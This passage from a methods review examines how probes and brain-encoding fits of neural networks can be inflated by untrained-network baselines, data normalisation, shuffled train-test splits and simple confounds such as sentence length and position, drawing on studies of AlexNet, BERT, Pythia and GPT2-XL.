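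The natural reply to the information-theoretic view is that researchers were asking about ease of extraction all along. In the earlier example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contain full information about their product, and so do the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, so mutual information does not distinguish between them. But a linear map can recover none of the product from the inputs and all of it from the units. Researchers usually mean this difference when they say that one layer represents a property and another does not. It also explains the gap between Alain and Bengio's probes on pixels and on deep layers.

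Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction, and their main objection is that nobody had defined it properly. They note that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it has enough units. One possible definition uses description length. Voita and Titov show that mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, and the code length also includes the extra bits needed to find or describe the rule.

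Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compares Hewitt and Liang's method, which randomises the labels, with the method of Pimentel and colleagues, which replaces the representation with a simpler one. It concludes that the two are equivalent as long as the control is random. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) still selects the probe with the highest estimate of mutual information, but acknowledges that this criterion does not match its question of how the information is spread across the units.

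The case for judging by ease of extraction is stronger when the claim is about concepts. If an unlimited probe can recover from a network whatever is in its input, then every such network "contains" every concept that people can recognise in that input, and saying that a network contains a concept is uninformative. But ease of extraction depends on the method used. A linear map is a sensible choice for studying what the rest of the network could readily use, because the next layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the same activations.

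## What untrained networks already predict

The simplest way to check whether a fit depends on training is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. If an encoding model reaches a correlation of 0.50 with the trained network and 0.45 with the untrained one, training added only 0.05. Untrained networks often predict surprisingly well, especially in vision, and in a few studies they have beaten trained ones.

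### Why random weights can score well

Random layers destroy less information than one might expect. Suppose a layer has $m$ units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. If $W$ is the matrix of weights, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2,$$

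because each of the $m$ units contributes $\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/m$ on average. With 1,000 units, the squared distance typically changes by only 4 or 5%. Two pictures with very different pixels therefore produce very different activations, and two similar pictures produce similar ones. Most networks also set negative values to zero, which distorts the distances but roughly preserves their order. An encoding model may therefore succeed with an untrained network simply because the pictures already contained the necessary information.

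The architecture may partly explain why Alain and Bengio's probe made fewer errors on random layers than on raw pixels, a difference that preserved information does not explain. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit responds to a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same filter at every position. Pooling then merges neighbouring positions. A filter with random weights still responds to some local pattern of light and dark wherever it appears, and after pooling, the response changes little if the pattern moves slightly. Engineers chose this structure because it suits images, so an untrained convolutional network already reflects some of what they knew about images.

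The number of units also matters. The random-features theorem shows that any sufficiently smooth function of the input can be linearly decoded from enough random nonlinear units, whatever the network was built for.

The meaning of a good fit depends on which explanation is right. If information in the input merely survived, the fit mostly reflects the pictures or sentences in the experiment. If width is responsible, the fit reflects the flexibility of the linear map. If the architecture is responsible, the network may have something real in common with the brain that it did not learn. Testing one untrained network is not enough to tell these cases apart, so researchers also have to vary the architecture and the width.

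### Training and fitting in the visual cortex

Some of the evidence comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares a network with a brain region without fitting a linear map between them. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the network's two activation vectors are, for example by subtracting their correlation from 1. They do the same with the brain region's activity patterns, then correlate the two lists of differences. The score is high if the same pairs of images produce similar patterns in both systems.

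Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare two versions of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with activity in the IT cortex of 15 adults who saw 92 images. One was the standard network, and the other was a variant that normalises its activations differently and starts with fixed filters that remove colour and emphasise edges. With random weights, the variant matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did in four of seven layers, and about equally well in the other three.

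That comparison changes both the architecture and the training. Truzzi and Cusack compared each architecture with its own untrained version. Training improved the standard AlexNet's match with IT in every layer except the first. Training the variant without labels worsened its match in layers 1 to 4, and training it to classify objects worsened its match in layers 2 to 5. No network reached the noise ceiling.

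The fixed edge filters may explain part of the variant's success. Truzzi and Cusack doubt this because an earlier study found that an edge detector matched IT much less well than AlexNet did. But edge filters could still help when random convolutional layers follow them.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured the effects of training and of fitting to brain data separately. They used nine image classifiers with 8 to 201 layers, and brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places. For the untrained versions, they drew random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained weights in each layer, so their baseline retained some information from training.

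To fit a network to IT, Storrs and colleagues found the 100 directions along which each layer's activations varied most across 3,020 other photographs. They then weighted each direction separately so that the differences between images matched those in IT as closely as possible, and tested the result on new images and new people. The table shows the average share of explainable variance in IT that the networks accounted for. All four versions also had a fitted weight for each layer as a whole.

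| | Original features | Reweighted features |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

Training added 7 percentage points with the original features and 27 points with the reweighted ones. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training produces many of the features that matter in IT, but not in the same proportions. They imagine, for example, a network that detects edges in every orientation but uses most of its units for one of them. It has all the right features, but its similarities between images will be wrong until someone reweights those features. Reweighting does less for an untrained network, presumably because it lacks many of the useful features.

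The lack of reweighting may also explain why training made so little difference in some earlier work. Truzzi and Cusack did not reweight features. When Storrs and colleagues compared individual layers without reweighting, only five of their nine networks had any layer where the trained version was significantly better. Comparing two studies can mislead if only one of them reweighted features, because an untrained network with reweighting (21%) did about as well as a trained one without it (19%).

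After training and reweighting, all nine architectures matched IT about equally well, and three did not differ significantly from the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Training and reweighting also improved the match with V1 (primary visual cortex), the first cortical area to receive visual information.

### How far architecture and width can go

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) tested how well untrained networks predict brain responses when they are much wider than usual. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built three types of random network: fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them; and convolutional networks. They then enlarged the last layer by orders of magnitude and linearly mapped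 its activations to recordings from single neurons in macaque V4 and IT and to human brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD).

All three types improved somewhat with width, but the convolutional networks became far better than the others. The best ones pooled over positions and increased the number of filters from layer to layer. In some cases they predicted macaque IT about as well as a trained AlexNet. In humans, they came close to AlexNet's performance in early visual cortex but reached only about 70% of it in higher visual areas.

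Two control experiments help explain the result. In the first, Kazemian and colleagues removed the step that sets negative values to zero. Predictions became much worse, and widening the network no longer helped. This is expected, because a stack of purely linear layers computes only weighted sums of the pixels, and adding a linear map on top still gives only weighted sums, however many units there are. In the second experiment, they shuffled the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a continuous patch. Predictions again became worse and width helped less, although the number of parameters stayed about the same.

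Width alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Fully connected networks and transformers of the same width did clearly worse than convolutional networks, and shuffling the pixels removed much of the convolutional networks' advantage. Much of the useful variation also lay along a fairly small number of directions, so the number of units overstates how many useful directions the linear map could use. In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) likewise argue that structure alone can help explain why networks and brains match.

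When Kazemian and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same untrained features to sort photographs into scene categories, it did far worse than one trained on AlexNet's features. Among the small networks of Yamins and colleagues, those that categorised objects better had also tended to predict IT better. The wide convolutional networks show that a network can have a high brain score without separating images well into the categories people use. Training made the most difference to predictions of the higher visual areas, which respond more to what an image depicts.

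*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (Kuhn et al.) used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that matched brain data well with random weights. The resulting networks matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did, both by regression and by RSA. Although their weights were untrained, the search used brain data to choose their architectures, so they were fitted to the brain in a way that an untrained AlexNet is not.

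### When a normalisation choice decides the winner

*Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Nils Leutenegger, April 2026) reported that networks with random weights could match V1 as well as trained ones. The study used RSA to compare small convolutional networks with V1 in three people who had seen 720 images for the THINGS dataset. An untrained network scored 0.030 higher than one trained in the usual way, a sizeable lead given that the lower estimate of the noise ceiling was only 0.051. In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the lead to how the first study had normalised the brain data.

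Brain scanners measure activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and some voxels give stronger signals than others whatever the image. If researchers do not subtract each voxel's average, these differences between voxels appear in every pattern. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One image changes them by 1, −2 and 1, and another by −1, 2 and −1. The changes are opposites, so their correlation is −1. But the full patterns are (11, 18, 31) and (9, 22, 29), which have a correlation of 0.94.

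With the shared profile left in, the remaining differences between patterns depend largely on how strongly each image activates the region overall. In V1, that strength rises with the image's contrast. Both networks predicted this overall strength about equally well, but it dominated the untrained network's list of differences more than the trained network's. It also dominated the brain's list, so the untrained network scored higher than the trained one.

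The April study normalised each voxel over the whole experiment. But all 720 images came from a single session, whose average differed from the experiment's, so a shared profile remained. Leutenegger compared normalisations in THINGS and in NSD, which has eight participants. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's score.

| Dataset | No normalisation | Over the whole experiment | Within each session |
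|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 images | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| NSD, one viewing per image | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

In NSD, the images were spread over many sessions, so either normalisation removed the profile. Before downloading the unnormalised NSD data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would take the lead on them, and it did in all eight participants. When he statistically removed the effect of overall response strength from both lists, its lead of 0.116 became a deficit of 0.009.

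Choices other than normalisation also mattered. Leutenegger ran 28 versions of the THINGS analysis, with different normalisations and measures of distance. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. In NSD with its standard normalisation, the untrained network was not clearly ahead in any of the 28. In THINGS, the untrained network led by 0.023 under one measure of distance whatever the voxel normalisation. This did not happen in NSD, and the difference remains unexplained.

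Encoding models avoid the problem with the shared profile because each voxel has its own regression, whose constant term absorbs the voxel's average response. With ridge regression, the trained network predicted voxel responses better than the untrained one in both datasets, including in all eight NSD participants. With the image divided into a 4-by-4 grid, the typical correlation in NSD was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

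But a very simple model predicted V1 better than either network. Leutenegger mapped the brightness and local contrast of each image and averaged both maps over the same grid. The maps predicted V1 with a correlation of 0.417. In THINGS, adding the trained network's activations to the maps did not improve the prediction, though this may be partly because of how they were combined. So although the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one, its fit is weak evidence for anything beyond brightness and contrast. In a region that responds to objects, both networks did better than the maps, and the trained network again did better than the untrained one.

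Truzzi and Cusack studied a different brain region and different networks, so Leutenegger's finding does not overturn theirs. But it shows that a small RSA advantage for an untrained network needs checking under other normalisations and with a fitted map.

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from electrodes inside the brain. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used recordings from seven young people with epilepsy as they watched feature films. It used ridge regression to predict the activity at each electrode from the activations of networks that process images, language or both. Neighbouring moments in a film resemble each other, so it held out continuous stretches for testing.

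Every trained network predicted the recordings better than its untrained version. In a statistical comparison at 278 electrodes, the trained networks did better at all of them. The average difference in correlation was 0.107, which is large given that the average correlation across all networks and electrodes was only 0.142. Some earlier studies had found little difference between trained and untrained language models.

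### A random-network test for probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random weights into a statistical test for probes. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for chance results.

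The test works as follows. A researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then makes $B$ random versions of the network, trains a new probe on each and records the scores $T^{(1)}_{\text{null}}, \dots, T^{(B)}_{\text{null}}$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{I}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

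where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With 100 random networks, if three of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $4/101$, or about 0.04.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real network. If training made no difference, the real network would be one more random draw, so its score would have a $1/101$ chance of being the highest of the 101. This is also the smallest p-value the test can produce with 100 random networks. More random networks allow smaller p-values, which a researcher needs when testing many layers. For 12 layers, a standard correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, and reaching that lower threshold requires at least 239 random networks.

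*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with 100 random networks each.

The first experiment used BERT, which has 12 layers, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Each probe received the activations averaged over all the words in a sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions, though the gap grew in the later layers.

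Random weights can do well on this task because they do not hide which words a sentence contains. Suppose each word $w$ has a random vector $e_w$ and appears $c_w$ times in a sentence of $n$ words. A linear probe with weights $a$ on the average vector computes

$$a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w\,(a \cdot e_w).$$

In effect, the probe gives each word a score, $a \cdot e_w$, and averages the scores. This average is enough to detect many positive reviews from words such as "wonderful". Random layers above the word vectors degrade this information but don't erase it.

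The second experiment used BERT to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. The trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions, but the other layers did not. Even the middle layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. A probe can tag many words correctly by recognising them, and it can do this even when the network's weights are random, as in the control tasks with GPT-2.

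The third experiment revisited work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. Such results had seemed to show that language models contain a model of the world. The experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised all its layers except the embeddings, which represent words and parts of words. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. After the random layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than probes on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random scores.

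That figure makes the gain sound larger than it was, because the random networks differed so little from one another that even a modest improvement amounts to many standard deviations.

### What the comparison leaves open

A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because the test measures only how much the trained network adds. Most of BERT's layers failed on parts of speech, although probes could predict them from every layer. The random versions also contained much of that information, because the words themselves carry it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own results and suggests trying a property that cannot be predicted from the words themselves with a linear map.

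Training may have added something even when a probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The sentiment probes had only 1,000 sentences for training and testing, so noise could easily have hidden a small real difference. The growing gap in BERT's later layers suggests that a larger experiment might have found one. A trained network also has little room to do better if a simple list of words already solves most of the task. It would have more room on a task that depends on word order, such as telling "not bad, just long" from "not long, just bad".

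The result also depends on what the researcher randomises, because each choice answers a different question.

| What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All weights are random | Whether training improved the fit at all |
| The embeddings stay, all later layers are random | Whether the later layers improved it |
| One block of layers is random | Whether that block matters |
| The network is only partly trained | When in training the fit appeared |
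| The labels are shuffled | Whether the target is decodable at all |

The place-name experiment kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so its $R^2$ of 0.45 before any further layer is not a baseline for an untrained network. Those embeddings probably reflect which words appear together in text, and names from the same part of the world tend to appear with similar words. With random embeddings, a probe could still use fragments that names share, such as "San" or "-ville", but it would have no information about a name whose parts it had not seen before, so the score would presumably be much lower. The experiment shows that much of the geography was already in the embeddings, but Pythia may have learned all of it during training.

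Keeping the embeddings also makes it easier to overestimate what the later layers contribute. The random layers lowered $R^2$ from 0.45 to 0.38, so trained layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would have scored higher than the random ones. To show that the later layers organise places more geographically, researchers would have to compare them with the embeddings as well as with random layers.

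## How language models' brain scores arise from confounds

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows how much training adds to a fit, but not which properties of the input the fit depends on. To find those properties, researchers build predictors from simpler ones, such as the number of words in a sentence, and check how much of the fit these predictors reproduce. Researchers have tested one influential claim about language models and the brain this way twice, on the same data that first supported it.

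### The 2021 claim

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The datasets are named after the researchers who first published them.

| Dataset | Task | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Ten people read short passages, one sentence at a time | Brain scans, one response per sentence |
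| Fedorenko | Five people read 52 separate sentences, one word at a time | 97 electrodes on the brain's surface, one response per word |
| Blank | Five people listened to eight stories | Brain scans every two seconds, averaged within 12 regions per person |

Pereira consists of two experiments. The larger has 96 passages of four sentences each, and the smaller has 72 passages of three or four sentences. All analyses covered only the language network, a set of brain areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

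Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a linear regression for every layer of every model, using 80% of the data, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They did this five times, holding out a different 20% each time. For each model, they took the best layer's correlation and divided it by a noise ceiling, which they estimated from how well other participants' recordings predicted each person's recordings.

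The best model was GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model trained to predict the next word of a text. It reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on the Pereira and Fedorenko data, and 32% on the Blank data. But the ceilings were low. Pereira's was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect score meant predicting about 10% of the total variance in the responses.

Schrimpf and colleagues also drew conclusions about mechanism from two other results. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, while skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relationship. Models with random weights also had surprisingly high brain scores, and the untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predicting upcoming words fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and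 that the models' architecture contributes to their match with the brain.

They had anticipated some objections. Random vectors as long as GPT2-XL's activations scored below 15%, so their length alone did not explain the result. The training and test items shared few sequences of words. Models that scored well on one dataset also tended to score well on the others, so the result did not seem to come from a quirk of one experiment. But none of these checks accounted for the order in which people had read the sentences.

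### Neighbouring sentences in the test set

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found that this order mattered a great deal. The 2021 study had used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random. The test set might contain the second sentence of a passage about beekeeping while the training set contained the first, third and fourth. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as slow changes in alertness. Because of this resemblance, called autocorrelation, a model can predict the response to the second sentence fairly well just by having similar activations for all sentences in the passage.

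Contiguous splits prevent this by keeping neighbouring samples together in either the training set or the test set. Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages in the Pereira dataset, whole sentences in the Fedorenko dataset and whole stories in the Blank dataset.

To measure how much shuffling had inflated the scores, they built a set of features that contains nothing except which items were neighbours. Its full name is the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, but "adjacency model" describes it well enough. They first gave every sentence its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and a 0 for all others. Then they blurred the values within each passage, but never across passages. For two passages of three sentences each, a simple blur produces these features:

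| Sentence | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each sentence now has features that overlap with those of its neighbours but not with those of sentences in the other passage. The features contain no words, grammar or meaning.

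Suppose that one voxel's responses to A1 and A3 were both 1.1 above average, and that A2 is in the test set. Weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2 on the first three columns fit both training sentences, since $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 1.1$, and they are the smallest weights that do. For A2 they predict

$$0.25 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1.2 = 1.0,$$

which is close to the responses on either side. With a contiguous split, all of passage A is in the test set. Every training sentence then has zeros in the first three columns, the ridge penalty keeps their weights at zero, and the model predicts the average response for all of passage A. The adjacency model therefore cannot predict anything on contiguous splits. In the real analysis of Pereira, the blur was wide enough to cover most of a passage, so the features mainly encoded which passage a sentence came from.

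On shuffled splits, the adjacency model predicted the Pereira responses better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, trying three ways of extracting GPT2-XL's activations, with and without a ridge penalty. GPT2-XL never did significantly better than the adjacency model on any of the three datasets.

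### Splitting up the explained variance

Two models can score equally well while predicting different parts of the response, so a higher score for the adjacency model does not yet show that it explains GPT2-XL's score. Variance partitioning measures the overlap. Researchers fit the simple features $S$ alone, the language model $L$ alone, and both together. The share of the language model's explained variance that the simple features also explain is

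$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{S+L} - R^2_S}{R^2_L}\right) \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the language model explains 3% of the variance in a voxel, the simple features explain 2%, and the two together explain 3.5%. The language model adds 1.5 points to what the simple features explain. That is half of its 3 points, so the simple features account for the other half.

Feghhi and colleagues gave each set of features its own ridge penalty, a method called banded ridge regression. A single penalty would tend to give too little weight to the simple features, because there may be only a handful of them, compared with a language model's 1,600 activations per layer. Adding features can also make predictions on held-out data worse, because the regression fits more noise. Where that happened, they used the best smaller combination of features for that voxel.

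By this measure, the adjacency model accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger Pereira experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. Some of that variance probably reflects language, since sentences in the same passage share a topic and are also presented close together in time. Shuffled splits make it impossible to separate the effects of topic and timing.

The choice of split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted the Pereira responses best, while with contiguous splits the middle layers did. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

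Contiguous splits are also harder because the test passages may cover subjects absent from the training data. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, found that scores on Pereira fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10 when they split by passage instead of by sentence. They could not tell how much of the drop came from autocorrelation and how much from unfamiliar subjects. Each of Pereira's 24 topics has three or four passages, so Feghhi and colleagues reduced the problem of unfamiliar subjects by keeping other passages on the same topic in the training set when they held one out.

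### How random weights encode sentence length

Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues then examined the untrained GPT2-XL. They suspected that it predicted brain responses through each sentence's length and position within the passage.

GPT2-XL processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a separate activation vector for each token. The brain data have only one response per sentence, so Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. Each layer of GPT2-XL contains units that apply a function called GELU, a smooth version of setting negative values to zero. If a unit's inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its outputs have a mean of about 0.28, because GELU removes most of the negative values and keeps most of the positive ones. The random weights that follow turn these positive means into a fixed vector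 $m$, which is part of every token's activations. If $e_i$ is the remaining part, which varies from token to token and averages zero, the sum for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m + e_i) = nm + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

The first term grows in proportion to sentence length, so a linear map can recover the length from the sum's component along $m$. Without GELU's positive mean, $m$ and the expected sum would be zero at any sentence length. The effect also depends on summing the vectors, because averaging them would divide the first term by $n$ and leave the same $m$ for every sentence.

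GPT2-XL also adds to each token a vector that depends only on the token's position. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage. The opening sentences of all passages occupy roughly the same token positions, so the sums over their tokens contain many of the same position vectors.

Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained GPT2-XL explained in the larger Pereira experiment and 100% in the smaller one. Adding the untrained network to these two properties did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel after correction for multiple tests.

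The untrained network's score had been the main evidence that the transformer, the architecture behind GPT2-XL and most current language models, is itself brain-like. But two numbers obtained by counting predicted the brain data as well as the untrained network did with its 1.5 billion random weights. In vision, by contrast, the architecture of untrained convolutional networks did contribute to their fit.

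### What training adds

The trained GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses on contiguous splits, although less well than on shuffled ones. Feghhi and colleagues tried to reproduce its predictions by starting with sentence length and position and adding more complex features one set at a time.

They first added static word embeddings, which ignore context. They then added sense embeddings, which distinguish between meanings of the same word, such as a bat that flies and a bat that hits a ball. Finally, they added features representing sentence structure. To make these, they generated 100 sentences for each original sentence, with the same grammatical structure but different nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and averaged GPT2-XL's activations over them. The table shows how much of the trained model's explained variance the features accounted for.

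| Features so far | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Feghhi and colleagues had replaced pronouns in the text with the nouns they referred to before computing the static embeddings. This replacement requires some understanding of context, so they repeated the analysis with GloVe, an older set of static embeddings, and left the pronouns alone. The results were 85.4% and 90.1%, so a model that doesn't process context accounted for most of what GPT2-XL explained. Results were similar with RoBERTa-Large in place of GPT2-XL. RoBERTa-Large learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides.

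Unlike sentence length, word embeddings carry information about what words mean, and a brain area that handles language should respond to meaning. So the part of the fit that they explain is not an artefact in the way that autocorrelation is. But the sum of a sentence's static embeddings is the same whatever order the words come in, so this part is weak evidence that GPT2-XL and the brain combine words in similar ways, and weaker evidence that both work by predicting the next word.

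In the larger experiment, adding GPT2-XL to all the other features raised $R^2$ from 0.0268 to 0.0319, an increase of about a fifth. This gain is small in absolute terms, but it is the part of the score most relevant to whether the model and the brain process context in similar ways.

Even word meaning is hard to isolate in the Pereira dataset. Hadidi and colleagues found that sentence position and word count accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe word embeddings explained, and over 80% of the variance that a model of sentence structure explained. They concluded that the dataset is poorly suited to identifying which features of language drive a model's brain score.

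### The other two datasets

In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises steadily from the first word of a sentence to the last. Feghhi and colleagues report that features encoding only a word's position accounted for 81.6% of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained. Adding the untrained network to those features did not significantly improve the prediction at any electrode. Shuffled splits distorted the results less than they did with brain scans, probably because electrical recordings have less autocorrelation. The adjacency model accounted for 56.8% of GPT2-XL's explained variance.

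The position effect in Fedorenko may well reflect language processing. The researchers who collected the recordings interpreted the rising activity as a sign that people were building up the meaning of the sentence. But a counter that goes from one to eight predicts the rise as well as GPT2-XL does, so we cannot tell from the fit whether GPT2-XL builds up meaning in a similar way or only tracks position.

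The problem was worst in the Blank dataset, where the adjacency model's $R^2$ on shuffled splits was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. On contiguous splits, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 regions significantly better than a constant did. The 2026 analysis, which extracted activations in other ways, found that the language models had some predictive power, but a model of position and word rate did better than any of them. Much of the signal came from the start of each story, when responses drift as a person begins to listen.

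### The link with next-word prediction

The claim that the brain is a predictor was based on comparisons between models, so Hadidi and colleagues repeated these with 45 models, 36 of them from the 2021 study. On contiguous splits, models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores only when the comparison included the two static embedding models. Those two do so poorly on both measures that they create a trend by themselves. Among the models that process context, they found no significant correlation in any dataset when they used the best way of extracting activations for each model. With shuffled splits, they found the correlation among these models in 6 of 12 analyses.

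The advantage of GPT2-XL and related models over models that read in both directions also shrank. The 2021 study had represented each sentence by the activations of its last token. The share of comparisons on Pereira that significantly favoured models that read only forwards was 51.1% with this method, but under 10% when the activations were summed or averaged over all tokens.

Schrimpf and colleagues relied on agreement between datasets as a safeguard. But shuffled splits gave the same models an advantage in all three datasets. When Hadidi and colleagues switched to contiguous splits and left out the static models, only one of nine correlations between datasets remained significant. A result can thus appear in several datasets because the same flaw affected the analysis of each.

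Reviewing the preprint of the extended study in *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffled splits had undermined the core results, but warned against applying the conclusion to the whole field. He pointed out that most research groups already used contiguous splits or separate test stories. Hadidi and colleagues later confirmed this, finding that only one of 28 studies that used other brain data had used shuffled splits.

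Nastase also considered the three datasets unusual because they have few participants and much of the material consists of short, isolated texts. He cited Caucheteux and King, who found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in recordings from about 100 people, and Antonello and Huth, who found it in people who each listened to five hours of stories. The published version of the reanalysis acknowledges that such studies tend to find a positive relationship, but it also cites mixed evidence, including Pasquiou and colleagues' finding that the relationship held within a class of models but not across classes.

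The reanalysis may be somewhat unfair to language models. With a few hundred sentences and noisy scans, a regression on 1,600 activations overfits more easily than one on five simple features, which lowers the language model's score. The restriction to the language network may also favour simple features. Nastase notes that the procedure for finding this network selects voxels with uniformly high responses to sentences, while an encoding model needs responses that differ from one sentence to the next. When a language model explains almost nothing, as in Blank, $\Omega$ also becomes unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. These problems don't make the shuffled scores trustworthy, but longer recordings and data from more of the brain might well show a larger contribution from context.

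### Evidence for a closer match

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for that contribution with stricter tests, using five brain datasets and holding out whole stories or topics. Schrimpf was one of the study's two senior researchers. On the Pereira dataset, holding out topics halved the trained models' scores and reduced the untrained models' scores even more. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones.

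To find out why, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared several untrained architectures. Those that combined information from all the tokens in a text, even by simply averaging, predicted brain responses better than those that used only the last token. Within a single transformer block, the best result came from attention, which mixes information between tokens, together with vectors that mark each token's position. They conclude that integrating context drives the scores of untrained models.

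This experiment does not distinguish their explanation from the one based on length and position. A transformer needs position vectors and the mixing of tokens to integrate context, but these also make position in a passage easy to read from random activations. The success of the plain average suggests that length is not the only factor, since averaging removes the length signal described above. Averaging keeps information about which words occurred, as it did when probes on a random BERT detected positive film reviews from averaged activations.

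AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the brain scores of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 stages of training on about 300 billion tokens. They used only the 128 units in each model that responded most selectively to sentences, so that the regressions were equally flexible. Brain scores stayed at the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, peaked at around 2 to 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

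Over the same period the models learned grammar, which AlKhamissi and colleagues measured with two sets of tests on rules such as subject-verb agreement. Brain scores tracked performance on these tests more closely than performance on six tests of world knowledge and reasoning, where the models kept improving long after brain scores had stopped rising. This fits with evidence that people with brain damage can lose language while keeping the ability to reason.

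It also helps reconcile the conflicting results on next-word prediction. In the Pythia models, better next-word prediction went with higher brain scores up to about 2 billion tokens of training, after which the relationship faded. Most of the models that Hadidi and colleagues compared had finished training, so they were probably past that point.

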